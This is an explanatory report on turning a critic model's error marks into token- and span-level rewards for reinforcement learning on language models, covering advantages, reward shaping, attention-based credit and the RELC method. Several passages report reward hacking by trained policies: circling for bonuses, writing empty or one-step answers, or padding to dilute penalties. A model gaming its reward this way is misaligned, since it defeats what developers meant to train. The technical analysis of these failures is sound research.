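# Turning a critic model's error marks into token- and span-level rewards

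## What the method does and where it came from

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by rewarding what it does well and penalising what it does badly. When developers use RL to improve a language model, the model usually writes a whole answer and receives one score for it. Since 2023, researchers have also tried having a second model mark the words, sentences or steps that are wrong in the answer. The training program then turns each mark into a penalty at that place in the text.

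Suppose a model answers a question about the Danube like this:

> The Danube rises in the Black Forest, flows through ten countries and reaches the Black Sea after about 1,850 kilometres.

The answer's only error is the river's length, which is about 2,850 kilometres, not 1,850. A single low score for the whole answer doesn't show where the error is, so training makes all twenty words less likely, including the correct details about the Black Forest and the ten countries. Training on many other answers, some with the right length and some with the wrong source for the river, may gradually concentrate the penalty on the incorrect figure. Marking "1,850" as the error locates the mistake immediately.

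### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program draws one according to those probabilities. In RL terms, each draw is an action, and the policy is the rule that turns the text so far into probabilities. The language model is that rule, so RL papers call the model in training "the policy". *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) sets the problem up this way.

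Training then runs in a loop. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and a scorer gives each answer a reward. The scorer may be a program that checks a final number, or a reward model, which is a network trained on human judgements to predict how good an answer is. The algorithm uses the rewards to compute an advantage for each token, a number that determines whether to raise or lower that token's probability, and by how much. It then adjusts the policy's weights, and the updated policy answers the next batch. Ordinarily the reward is a sequence-level reward, which is zero at every token except the last, where it equals the score for the whole answer. A dense reward gives separate scores to many tokens in the answer.

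Two algorithms recur throughout this literature. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the older one, PPO, which limits how far one round of updates can move the policy. At the setting that did best in the paper's tests, moving a token's probability more than 20% in the favoured direction does not improve the training objective any further. To compute advantages, PPO normally trains a second network, the value model, which predicts the remaining reward from a partial text.

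*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the newer algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt (64 in that work), compares each answer's reward with the group average, and gives every token of an answer the same advantage.

GRPO dropped the value model partly to save memory and compute, since a value model is typically about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train a value model to be accurate at every token when the only reward arrives at the last one. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that PPO-style methods have since fallen out of favour for much the same reasons. But plain GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it treats "Black Forest" and "1,850" alike. Any finer distinction has to come from another source, which is a good part of the appeal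 of error marks.

### Two things called a critic

RL textbooks and many current papers use "critic" to mean the value model. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) defines its critic as a function that estimates expected future reward from a partial text. PPO-style training updates that function after each batch of outputs because its estimates have to fit the current policy. Shan and colleagues use the word in the same sense, although their critic looks like a reviewer. It is a language model that reasons in writing about a half-finished solution and then rates the chance of success with an integer from 0 to 10.

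The error-marking model reads text that the policy has already written and labels the faulty parts. In the Danube example, a value model can forecast the final score when the sentence has only got as far as "after about", while the error-marking model reads the finished sentence and labels "1,850" as faulty. Here, "value model" means the forecasting network, and "critic" means only the model that marks errors.

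Shan and colleagues argue that a value estimate leaves the training objective unchanged in expectation because the algorithm subtracts it as a baseline. Rewards added at intermediate steps do change the objective, and they expose the training to reward hacking, where the policy raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Shan and colleagues are promoting their own value model, and their claim holds strictly only when the algorithm just subtracts the estimate. PPO's usual advantage formula also uses the estimate in place of part of the future reward, so a bad estimate biases the update. Still, they seem right that intermediate rewards are riskier, because when a critic wrongly marks a correct phrase, the objective itself trains the policy to avoid that phrase.

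### Credit assignment and sample efficiency

The credit assignment problem is working out which actions produced a good or bad result. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". For a language model, each token is a decision. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) puts a solution to an easy maths problem at around 500 tokens and one to a hard competition problem at up to 30,000 or more. When a model works as an agent, using tools over many turns, the total routinely reaches 100,000 to 500,000.

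Giving every token equal credit is crude, but Zhang thinks it works reasonably well on the shorter texts. It fails in a long agent run because a single wrong tool call at the third turn gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

A critic's marks don't fully solve the credit assignment problem, which is to find the tokens that caused the bad result, because a critic labels the tokens that are wrong. In the Danube example, these are the same tokens. In a long derivation they may differ, because the model may have written the false equation in line nine only because it chose a hopeless method in line two. Zhang therefore classes the outputs of critics and judges as proxies for credit, unless someone has checked them against what happens when the model continues from the point being judged or takes a different action there.

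Better credit assignment should improve sample efficiency, meaning that the policy improves more for each output it samples. Papers often claim this, but what the claim means depends on whether they count sampled outputs, training steps, total computation or calls to the critic. A method can easily do better on one of these measures and worse on another, since a critic that reads every answer makes each answer more informative but also requires more computation.

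Fast learning also doesn't guarantee the best final performance. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with two other algorithms on 49 Atari games. PPO had the highest average reward over all of training in 30 games, but over the last hundred episodes it led in only 19, while ACER, one of the other two algorithms, led in 28.

### From human marks to model marks

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training on human judgement, people say which of two or more answers they prefer, and a reward model learns to predict the preference. Wu and colleagues pointed out that people find this comparison hard when the answers are long and each has its own mix of faults, so they asked annotators to mark the faults instead.

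Their main experiment used questions that need a paragraph-length answer, with reference passages supplied. The policy was T5-large, a small language model by current standards, which they had first fine-tuned on 1,000 example answers. For about 2,800 further questions, annotators read one model answer each and looked for three kinds of error:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, recorded per sub-sentence (a stretch between commas or semicolons)
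- false or unverifiable facts, recorded per sentence
- missing information, recorded for the answer as a whole

The units were based on where annotators agreed. Two people marking the same answer seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed fairly well on whether a given sub-sentence or sentence contained one. Annotation took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing four answers in pairs.

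Annotators cannot read every new output during training, so Wu and colleagues trained three reward models to replace them, one per kind of error. The relevance and fact models gave each segment +1 if they classified it as error-free and −1 if they didn't, and the training program assigned that reward to the segment's last token. The completeness model gave one reward for the whole answer. PPO then trained the policy on a weighted sum of the three models' rewards.

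For comparison, they trained a second policy in the ordinary way, on preferences from the same annotators. On 200 test questions, human evaluators favoured the policy with local rewards on all three kinds of error. Its lead in overall quality was modest, with evaluators rating it better in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5% and tied in the rest. Compared with the model it started from, the policy with local rewards improved mostly in factual accuracy and barely in irrelevance and repetition.

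It is unclear how much of this gain came from knowing where the errors were, because the two policies also differed in the number and quality of their reward models. The completeness model picked the better of two answers 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the ordinary preference model, which is not far above chance.

Their smaller experiment better isolates the effect of where the reward is placed. The task was to stop GPT-2, an older language model, from producing toxic text, and both versions used the same automatic toxicity detector, Perspective. One version scored the complete text. The other scored each sentence by how much it changed the toxicity of the text so far. Those changes add up to the toxicity of the complete text, apart from a constant, so both policies were trained on the same total and only the placement of the reward differed.

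Toxicity, taken as the worst of four samples per prompt and averaged over prompts, was 0.192 for the untrained model, 0.130 after training with a single score per text and 0.081 after training with sentence scores. Sentence scores also reduced toxicity in fewer training steps. The result is limited because the texts ran to at most 48 tokens, perhaps two or three sentences, and because the detector that supplied the reward also measured the outcome. Sentence scores require a call to the detector for every sentence, rather than one per text.

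Wu and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether a model like GPT-4 could replace people in giving this feedback. Others soon tried this, including Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*. They argued that human marks are expensive and that reward models trained on them tend to work for only one task, and they instead prompted a general-purpose language model to pick out the good and bad phrases. The wider field has grown quickly since. Zhang's survey includes 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026 and treats language models that evaluate partial work in words as a new branch with no direct equivalent in older RL.

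### Four choices that separate the systems

Systems that turn marks into rewards share the same outline, and most of the differences between them come down to four decisions.

- Who marks. People can do it, but only ahead of time, so during training a model always does the marking. It may be a model trained on human marks, a general language model with a prompt, or a detector built for one kind of error, such as mistranslation.
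- What unit gets the mark. It can be a word, a phrase, a sentence, a factual claim or a step of reasoning. A smaller unit puts the penalty closer to the error, but the disagreement among Wu's annotators over boundaries suggests that precision soon runs out. An omission has no location at all.
- What number a mark becomes. Plus or minus one is the simplest scheme, and others grade errors by severity. The size of the number matters as much as its sign. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, the average answer became about a third shorter and its factual score dropped from 0.860 to 0.760.
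- Whether a sequence-level reward stays. If marks can only subtract, a policy can avoid every penalty by writing almost nothing, and a score for the whole answer pulls against that. Wu and colleagues saw a mild version when they removed their completeness model: the answers stayed concise and factual but left out relevant information.

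## How a penalty on a few words changes the training update

After a critic marks two words as wrong, the training program must still calculate how much to change the probability of every word in the answer, including the unmarked ones. Most programs do this with a rule called the policy gradient. The same two marks can have quite different effects depending on where the rule uses them.

A shorter answer about the Danube will serve as the example:

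> The Danube rises in the Swiss Alps and reaches the Black Sea.

If each word counts as one token and the full stop is ignored, the answer has twelve tokens. Tokens 6 and 7, "Swiss Alps", are wrong, because the river rises in the Black Forest.

### Returns and advantages

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give the policy gradient in a general form, which for a text of $T$ tokens is:

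$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

- $s_t$ is the prompt plus all tokens before position $t$, and $a_t$ is the token at position $t$.
- $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gives to that token.
- $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make that token more likely.
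- $\Psi_t$ is a number that scales the push. A negative value makes the token less likely.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the answers the policy might write, which the program estimates from a batch of samples.

A critic's marks affect the update only through $\Psi_t$. One option is to set $\Psi_t$ to the total reward of the answer. Another is the return, which counts only the rewards from token $t$ onwards:

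$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, and the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. At $\gamma = 1$ there is no discounting.

The advantage goes a step further and compares a token with what the policy would have done on average. It is $A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$, where $V$ is the expected return before the policy picks the token and $Q$ is the expected return after it. Nobody knows these numbers exactly, so PPO-style programs train a value model to approximate $V$ and compute the generalized advantage estimate:

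$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

$\delta_t$ is the reward at this token plus the change in the forecast. The setting $\lambda$, also between 0 and 1, controls how much the later terms count. At $\lambda = 1$ the estimate equals the return minus the forecast, which is noisy but doesn't rely on the value model being right. At $\lambda = 0$ only $\delta_t$ remains, which is much less noisy but is biased by the value model's errors. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the worse problem. More samples average out noise, but a biased update can converge to a poor policy even with unlimited samples.

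### Four ways to penalise "Swiss Alps"

The table shows the weight $\Psi_t$ on each token under four schemes, all with the value model fixed at zero.

| Token | One score of −1 | −1 on each wrong token, summed | The same, discounted at 0.95 | −1 written directly as the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 The | −1 | −2 | −1.51 | 0 |
| 2 Danube | −1 | −2 | −1.59 | 0 |
| 3 rises | −1 | −2 | −1.67 | 0 |
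| 4 in | −1 | −2 | −1.76 | 0 |
| 5 the | −1 | −2 | −1.85 | 0 |
| 6 Swiss | −1 | −2 | −1.95 | −1 |
| 7 Alps | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 8–12 and reaches the Black Sea | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one score, the reward is −1 at the last token and zero before it, so every token has a return of −1.

Moving the penalty to the two wrong tokens removes it from "and reaches the Black Sea", but "The Danube rises in the" now gets −2, twice what it had before. The increase comes from adding two penalties of −1. With −0.5 on each wrong token, the opening words would still get −1, the same as under the single score. Without a value model, then, summing the marks improves the training signal only for the words after the error.

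Penalizing earlier words makes sense when one of them led to the error. In a long derivation, for example, choosing a method that can't work can cause a mistake many steps later. In the Danube sentence, the earlier words didn't cause the error, so penalizing them only adds noise to the update.

Discounting at 0.95 barely helps, because the first word still gets 77% of the penalty on "Swiss". Schulman and colleagues give the rule of thumb that a discount cuts off rewards much more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps away. Here that is 20 tokens, which is longer than the whole answer. Setting $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$ would give the same column, because only the product $\gamma\lambda$ matters when the value model always predicts zero.

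In the last column, the program skips returns and assigns −1 directly to tokens 6 and 7. This is the same as setting the discount to zero, so each token is penalized only for its own mark. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same distinction between GRPO variants that change the reward and those that change the advantage computed from it.

Programs often combine a direct term with a score for the whole answer. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) adds a weighted token reward to GRPO's usual advantage. The weight is 1 by default and lower if the scorer is unreliable. Suppose the Danube answer did better than its group and has an advantage of +1. Adding −1 at the marks leaves "Swiss Alps" at 0 and everything else at +1, so the update neither encourages nor discourages the wrong words. If the answer has an advantage of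 −1, the wrong words get −2 and the rest get −1. The sum over the answer moves from +12 to +10 in the first case and from −12 to −14 in the second. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes this as a general problem with additive terms, which make the size of the update vary from answer to answer unless the program rescales it. BALTO, a method for answers based on documents, uses balanced token advantages.

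### What a good value model does

A value model that has learned what the policy tends to write can remove the penalty from the opening words. Suppose the policy always begins "The Danube rises in the", continues with "Swiss Alps" in 40% of samples and "Black Forest" in the rest, and then finishes correctly. Each wrong token gets a reward of −1, with no discounting. The expected return is 0.4 × −2 = −0.8 from the start until the policy picks token 6. After "Swiss", the expected return from the remaining tokens is −1, because "Alps" always follows.

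At $\lambda = 0$ the advantages come out like this:

- Tokens 1 to 5 get 0, since the forecast doesn't move.
- "Swiss" gets −1 + (−1) − (−0.8) = −1.2.
- "Alps" gets −1 + 0 − (−1) = 0.
- In the samples that go right, "Black" gets 0 + 0 − (−0.8) = +0.8, although the critic put no mark on it.

The critic marked both words, but the value model puts the whole penalty on "Swiss", where the policy had more than one plausible option. The value model also gives positive credit to parts of the correct samples.

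At $\lambda = 1$, the opening words get −1.2 when the answer goes wrong, which happens 40% of the time, and +0.8 when it goes right, which happens 60% of the time. These average to zero, so the penalty on the opening disappears only over many samples. A $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 mixes this behavior with that of $\lambda = 0$.

This depends on an accurate value model. In scaling experiments by Shan and colleagues, conventional value models did not reliably improve as they got larger. Zhang says the quality of PPO's token-level baselines for language models is still debated. GRPO has no value model, so it can't shift the penalty this way.

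### What local rewards gain when the total stays the same

Splitting the original −1 into −0.5 on "Swiss" and −0.5 on "Alps" doesn't change the answer's total reward. If a program does this for every possible answer, with no discount, each policy's expected total reward stays the same, and so do the objective and its gradient. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER*, which presents a method for redistributing delayed rewards, that the best policies also stay the same, even when the redistribution is bad.

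Starting the return at the current token makes the gradient estimate less noisy. Under the single score, "and reaches the Black Sea" gets −1 for a mistake that the policy had already made. Averaged over all the words the policy might have written at that point, this −1 has no effect, because the probabilities must sum to one and pushing down every candidate in proportion to its chance of being drawn cancels out. In an actual sample, though, the program pushes down only the word that was drawn, so it needs many samples before those pushes cancel. A return that starts at the current token leaves them out, so the program needs fewer samples to estimate the same gradient.

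Small penalties placed near the errors normally lower the variance of the update. This is consistent with the toxicity experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which sentence scores worked better than one score per text with the same total. But redistributing a reward can also raise the variance. Putting +10 on one word and −11 on another, for example, would keep the total at −1 and make the update noisier.

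Dropping earlier rewards from a token's return is safe only if the token could not have affected them. A critic that reads the finished answer can break this condition. Suppose the policy had written "The Danube rises in the Swiss Alps, according to a common mistake". The critic would leave "Swiss Alps" unmarked because of the last five words. Those words would get no credit for avoiding the penalty at tokens 6 and 7, since their returns include only rewards from their own position onward. The objective is still the same, but the expected update is no longer exactly its gradient. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prefer to give each step the change in a running prediction of the final result, partly because shares computed from later text tend to be noisy.

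Their paper also explains when it is correct to use rewards directly as advantages. In their terms, an optimal redistribution gives each step exactly the change in expected outcome that it causes, so no expected reward is left for later. The program then needs only the immediate rewards. In the Danube example, this would put about −1.2 on "Swiss" and 0 on "Alps". A critic that puts −1 on both is close, but only because the mistake and the decision behind it are next to each other.

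Some methods redistribute the advantage rather than the reward, which has a different effect on the update. *ARCA* (2026) multiplies the whole-answer advantage by token weights that sum to one, and describes this as leaving the reward signal unchanged. The reward is unchanged, but the first token is now credited only with its own share, whereas an ordinary return would also include the shares of all later tokens. The expected update therefore generally changes unless the weights are all equal.

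*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gives a stricter test of what token rewards add. Plain GRPO sums each answer's token directions into one direction, and its update is a weighted sum of these answer directions. If a dense reward only produces another weighted sum of the same answer directions, a different set of whole-answer scores could have produced the same update. The token rewards contribute only the part of the update that no such reweighting can produce. Penalizing "Swiss Alps" while leaving "Black Sea" alone would normally produce such a part, but penalizing the entire sentence a little more would not.

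### When marks change the objective

Most critic systems keep the existing score rather than splitting it up, and also subtract penalties, which changes the objective the policy is trained to maximise.

Suppose an answer to the Danube question scores 1 if it gives the source and the mouth correctly and 0 if it gets the source wrong. A cautious answer that mentions only the Black Sea scores 0.5. A policy that gets the source right 60% of the time should attempt the full answer, because its expected score is 0.6. Now subtract 1 for each wrong token. If a wrong source contains two wrong tokens, the expected score of the full answer falls to 0.6 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, and the policy should give the cautious answer instead.

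Some developers would want the critic to change the training objective, especially if the old score was too lenient about errors. But the size of the penalty then helps define a good answer, and so does every mark the critic wrongly puts on correct text.

If advantages are written directly, the update may not be the gradient of any objective. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) studied the common update that discounts rewards inside the return but doesn't apply a matching discount to later steps of the episode. They proved that for every discount below 1, including zero, there are tasks where this update is not the gradient of any function. This result covers both the discounted and direct columns of the table.

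The proof uses a very small task. The agent either stops or goes on, and only after going on can it pick an option that earns a reward of 1. With the discount set to zero, training never adjusts the parameter for going on, because going on earns no immediate reward. But the more often the agent goes on, the larger the expected adjustment to the parameter for the later choice. If the two adjustments were the gradient of a single function, the derivative of each with respect to the other's parameter would have to be equal. Here one derivative is zero and the other is positive, so no such function exists.

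An update that isn't a gradient can still lead to a reasonable policy, and Nota and Thomas also checked whether this one does. In another of their tasks, a single parameter controls the choice at every step. Always taking one option earns +99 in total, and always taking the other earns −99. With the discount factor at zero, the update drives the agent towards −99, because a small immediate reward favours the bad option and the large reward comes too late to count.

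These tasks were built to make the update fail, so we can't infer from them how often it fails in text. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) takes a milder view of the same update, treating it as a biased approximation to the undiscounted gradient. Still, a similar failure in text is easy to imagine. A policy working on a proof might produce a false step, then identify the error and reach the right argument as a result. A direct penalty discourages the false step regardless of what came after.

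### Potential-based shaping

RL researchers ran into trouble with extra rewards long before language models. In one experiment from 1998, a program learning to cycle towards a goal got a bonus for progress, and it learned to ride in circles and collect the bonus again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ should have the form:

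$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Riding in a circle brings the cyclist back to the same potential, so without discounting, the bonuses and penalties along the way add up to zero. Ng and colleagues showed that rewards of this form never change which policies are best, and that any other added reward may do so unless one knows more about the task.

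For tasks that end, the potential must also be zero in every final state. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives this as the only requirement in that setting. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) has the same condition for potentials that depend on the whole history, and adds that the discount in the formula must match the discount in the return.

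The final-state condition rules out most critic marks. Every token makes the text longer, so it never returns to an earlier state. If each mark depended only on the text up to that point, one could therefore define $\Phi$ as the running total of penalties, and every mark would be a difference of potentials. The potential would be −1 after "Swiss" and −2 after "Alps". But it must return to zero at the end of the answer, so the last token would have to earn +2, cancelling the two penalties. The undiscounted returns would then be 0 for tokens 1 to 6, +1 for "Alps" and +2 for everything after it. These returns don't change the average update, because each depends only on the text before the token.

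No critic system cancels out its penalties at the end, and doing so would have little point if the marks are the only sign of the error. Potential-based shaping is useful when the sequence-level score already penalizes the mistake and the developer only wants the policy to learn to avoid it faster. Schulman and colleagues showed that the generalized advantage estimate can be read as a discounted sum of rewards shaped by the value model, so a good value model already does what a good potential would do.

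If the critic is updated during training, the potential changes along with the policy and the standard guarantee no longer applies directly. *Length Value Model* (2026) therefore recommends keeping the potential fixed. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* cites a 2012 result that extends the guarantee to changing potentials. The recommendation and the result are compatible as long as the rewards keep the potential-difference form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that the extension doesn't cover arbitrary bonuses that vary over time.

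### Redistributing a score by attention

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed a token reward that they say does satisfy the shaping condition. Their method, Attention Based Credit, needs no critic. It uses attention weights from the last layer of the reward model, a transformer that scores the finished answer. These weights determine how much each token contributes to the layer's output. The method averages them over the layer's attention heads, rescales them to sum to one over the answer, and gives each token the corresponding share of the score. If "Swiss" and "Alps" each had 40% of the attention, a score of −1 would give each of them −0.4 and spread the remaining −0.2 over the other ten words.

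The proof defines the potential as the final score multiplied by the sum of the attention shares so far. At the end of the answer the shares add up to one, so the potential equals the score, but the final-state condition requires it to be zero. The conclusion still holds because the version in the proof adds these shares of the score to the original score, which doubles every answer's total and so doesn't change the ranking of policies. In practice, Chan and colleagues often use a weighted mix of the two that keeps each answer's total unchanged, which is safe for the same reason as RUDDER.

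The potential still depends on the score and attention of the finished text, neither of which exists when the policy writes "Swiss". They avoid this problem by treating the rest of the answer as determined by the text so far, or by averaging over continuations. With ordinary sampling, later words can change an earlier word's share, so the expected update may differ even though the best policies stay the same.

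*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar argument with a more serious error. It starts from potential differences between reasoning steps, which under GRPO add up to a single bonus on the finished answer. That bonus equals the final potential, which isn't zero, so the shaping theorem's guarantee doesn't apply.

Chan and colleagues tested their method with PPO on three tasks, keeping the total reward per answer constant. They compared it with the usual single score and with a version that spreads the score evenly over all tokens. The numbers are average rewards during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

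| Task | Policy model | Attention | Single score | Uniform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
| One-turn dialogue | OpenLLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

On film reviews, the attention method reached the single score's best reward in fewer than half as many steps. On summaries, the intervals overlap. On dialogue, the uniform version gets most of the improvement without using any information about which words matter. When Chan and colleagues required longer film reviews, up to 140–160 tokens, training with the single score often collapsed, while all the versions with token rewards stayed stable.

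So at least some of the benefit of dense rewards comes from having a reward nearby, whether or not it is on the right word. One likely reason is that the advantage estimate shrinks distant rewards. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a reward at token 150 is multiplied by about 0.0005 in the first token's advantage, so the advantages of early words depend almost entirely on the value model's forecasts. Chan and colleagues did find that the value model's training error was much lower with the attention-based rewards. They also say they did not search extensively for better settings, so the single score might do better with tuning. The uniform version is a useful control when testing a critic, because a comparison with a single score alone will tend to make the critic look better than it is.

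A critic can mark one phrase as wrong and another as right, but attention weights are never negative, so they give every token a reward with the same sign as the whole answer's score. If the Danube answer scores −1, the correct phrase "Black Sea" gets a small penalty along with the wrong one, "Swiss Alps".

### Why length changes

When a program adds up the marks, the total depends on the number of tokens or steps. If the policy makes two errors in every twelve tokens and each error scores −1, a 12-token answer totals −2 on average, a 24-token answer −4 and an empty answer 0. At any point in the answer, stopping gives a return of zero from then on, while continuing gives a negative expected return, so the policy learns to write less.

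Positive rewards, by contrast, favour longer answers. With +1 for each correct token and −1 for each wrong one, the Danube sentence earns 10 − 2 = +8 despite its error. Adding twelve true but irrelevant words raises the total to +20. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes the same effect outside language, where a bonus at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending.

Direct advantages weaken the incentive to write short answers, because a penalty on "Swiss Alps" no longer counts against the earlier decision to keep writing. They don't remove the incentive to write long ones. If every ordinary token gets +1 and the end-of-text token gets nothing, training keeps reinforcing the choice to continue without ever reinforcing the choice to stop.

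The baseline can also introduce a length effect. *Stop Summation* (2025) trained policies on scores for each step of a mathematical solution and tried subtracting the average step score of the other answers in the group. Among answers with equal overall process scores, those with more steps lost more. The policy learned to write one enormous step, which avoided the penalty without shortening the text. In other runs it ended up giving replies such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or empty replies. The paper mainly proposes replacing the sum of step rewards with a minimum-form return, in which the worst step determines the return.

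Training programs can also correct for length when they average the per-token terms into one update. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, describes runs in which answers kept getting longer, typically between steps 100 and 200, while accuracy had stopped improving. It recommends averaging over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers, or using a variant called DrGRPO, with a hard limit on length as a backstop. But when the reward comes from error marks, averaging within each answer lets a policy dilute its penalties by padding. The weight of each mark falls from 1/12 in a 12-token answer to 1/120 in a 120-token answer.

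## A prompted language model that quotes good and bad phrases

*DRLC* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human marks and trained reward models used by Wu and colleagues with a prompted critic. The training program rewards or penalises the policy at the phrases the critic quotes. The figures below come from the paper's February 2024 version, which calls the method DRLC. This report calls it RELC, as another version of the paper does.

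### From the prompt to the reward

The critic's prompt contains a description of the task with step-by-step instructions, three worked examples, and the output to be marked. For the sentiment task, where the policy should write positive text, the critic's instructions are to imagine being a human annotator and quote the shortest phrases that carry a positive or negative feeling. The critic should skip neutral words and answer "None identified" if it finds nothing.

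The program gives +1 to each token in a positive phrase, −1 to each token in a negative phrase and 0 to the rest. It then adds these numbers to the ordinary sequence-level reward:

$$r_t = \alpha_1\, r_t^{\text{ex}} + \alpha_2\, r_t^{\text{in}}$$

Here $r_t^{\text{ex}}$ is the sequence-level reward and $r_t^{\text{in}}$ is the critic's reward for token $t$. Cao and colleagues list weights of $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.2$ for all three tasks. PPO trains the policy on the combined reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The critic stays fixed during training, which becomes a risk once the policy learns to write text the critic misjudges.

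Suppose the prompt is "The film has a" and the policy continues with "brilliant opening but a dull and lifeless ending". A sentiment classifier gives the text −2. The critic quotes "brilliant opening" as positive and "dull and lifeless" as negative. Counting each word as one token, with no discount, the rewards and returns are:

| Word | Weighted reward | Return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| brilliant | +0.2 | −2.2 |
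| opening | +0.2 | −2.4 |
| but | 0 | −2.6 |
| a | 0 | −2.6 |
| dull | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| and | −0.2 | −2.4 |
| lifeless | −0.2 | −2.2 |
| ending | −2 | −2 |

With ordinary PPO, the return would be −2 in every row. The critic's marks shift these returns by at most 0.6, and "brilliant" still has a negative return because the classifier's score and the later penalties both lower it. Whether the update makes "brilliant" more likely depends on the value model's forecast at that point.

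Rewarding every token in a phrase also means that longer quotations receive larger penalties. In the example, "dull and lifeless" receives a total penalty of 0.6, while "dull" alone would receive 0.2. The "and" is penalised as much as the adjectives. Asking for the shortest possible phrase limits how much the reward depends on where the critic starts and stops quoting.

Even with a small weight, word-level penalties can add up. In the toxicity task, the sequence-level reward runs from 0 for toxic text to 1 for harmless text. If each word in a toxic phrase gets −1 before weighting, as negative words do in the sentiment task, five marked words lower the total reward by as much as the full range of the sequence-level reward.

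A policy could normally reduce such penalties by writing less. Cao and colleagues limited this by requiring 15 to 20 new tokens in the sentiment task and 30 to 50 in the other two. Their experiments therefore can't show how the rewards would affect length if the policy could stop at any point.

### Marking a summary to match its score

For summaries, the critic also gets the source document and a score for the summary. The printed prompt describes this score as the summary's overlap with a human-written reference, which the critic isn't given. The critic's instructions are to mark segments that make a match with the reference unlikely, and to mark fewer when the score is high.

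This makes the critic's task closer to explaining a score than choosing one. A low score pushes the critic to mark faults even where it would otherwise find none. In the prompt's example, a 13-word summary has a score of 0.4 out of 10, and the marks cover ten of its words, leaving only "People switched universities". Marks that cover three-quarters of a text give the policy little more information about where the errors are than a single low score does.

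The toxicity examples have a different problem. One sentence says that women shouldn't bother with physics. The marked phrases are "even bother with" and "just not cut out for it", both harmless in most sentences, while "women" is unmarked. The insult comes from combining these words, so no single phrase contains the fault. A penalty on "not cut out for it" after "women" still needn't discourage the phrase everywhere, because the policy's probabilities depend on the preceding text.

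Still, sentiment and toxicity are well suited to this method. A single word, such as "worst" or a swear word, often determines how a classifier rates a short text, and a critic can recognise such words without checking any facts. To find a false claim in a summary, however, a critic must compare the summary with its source.

### Results with GPT-3.5 as the critic

In the main experiments, the policy was GPT-2 Large, an old and fairly small model, and the critic was the far more capable GPT-3.5.

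For sentiment, the policy learned to continue the openings of film reviews. A classifier trained on film reviews supplied the sequence-level reward. Cao and colleagues then tested the policy on prompts from general web text, including 2,500 for which all 25 of the original GPT-2 Large's continuations had been negative. A second classifier, trained on another dataset, measured how many of the policy's continuations were positive.

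For toxicity, the reward came from Perspective, the same automatic detector that Wu and colleagues used. Training focused on prompts likely to produce toxic text, and the test used 10,000 non-toxic prompts with 25 continuations each. For summaries of Reddit posts, the reward came from a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 92,000 human comparisons of summaries.

| Test | Before RL | PPO | RELC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
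| Positive continuations, negative prompts | 0% | 43.13% | 59.50% |
| Positive continuations, neutral prompts | 50.02% | 94.10% | 95.56% |
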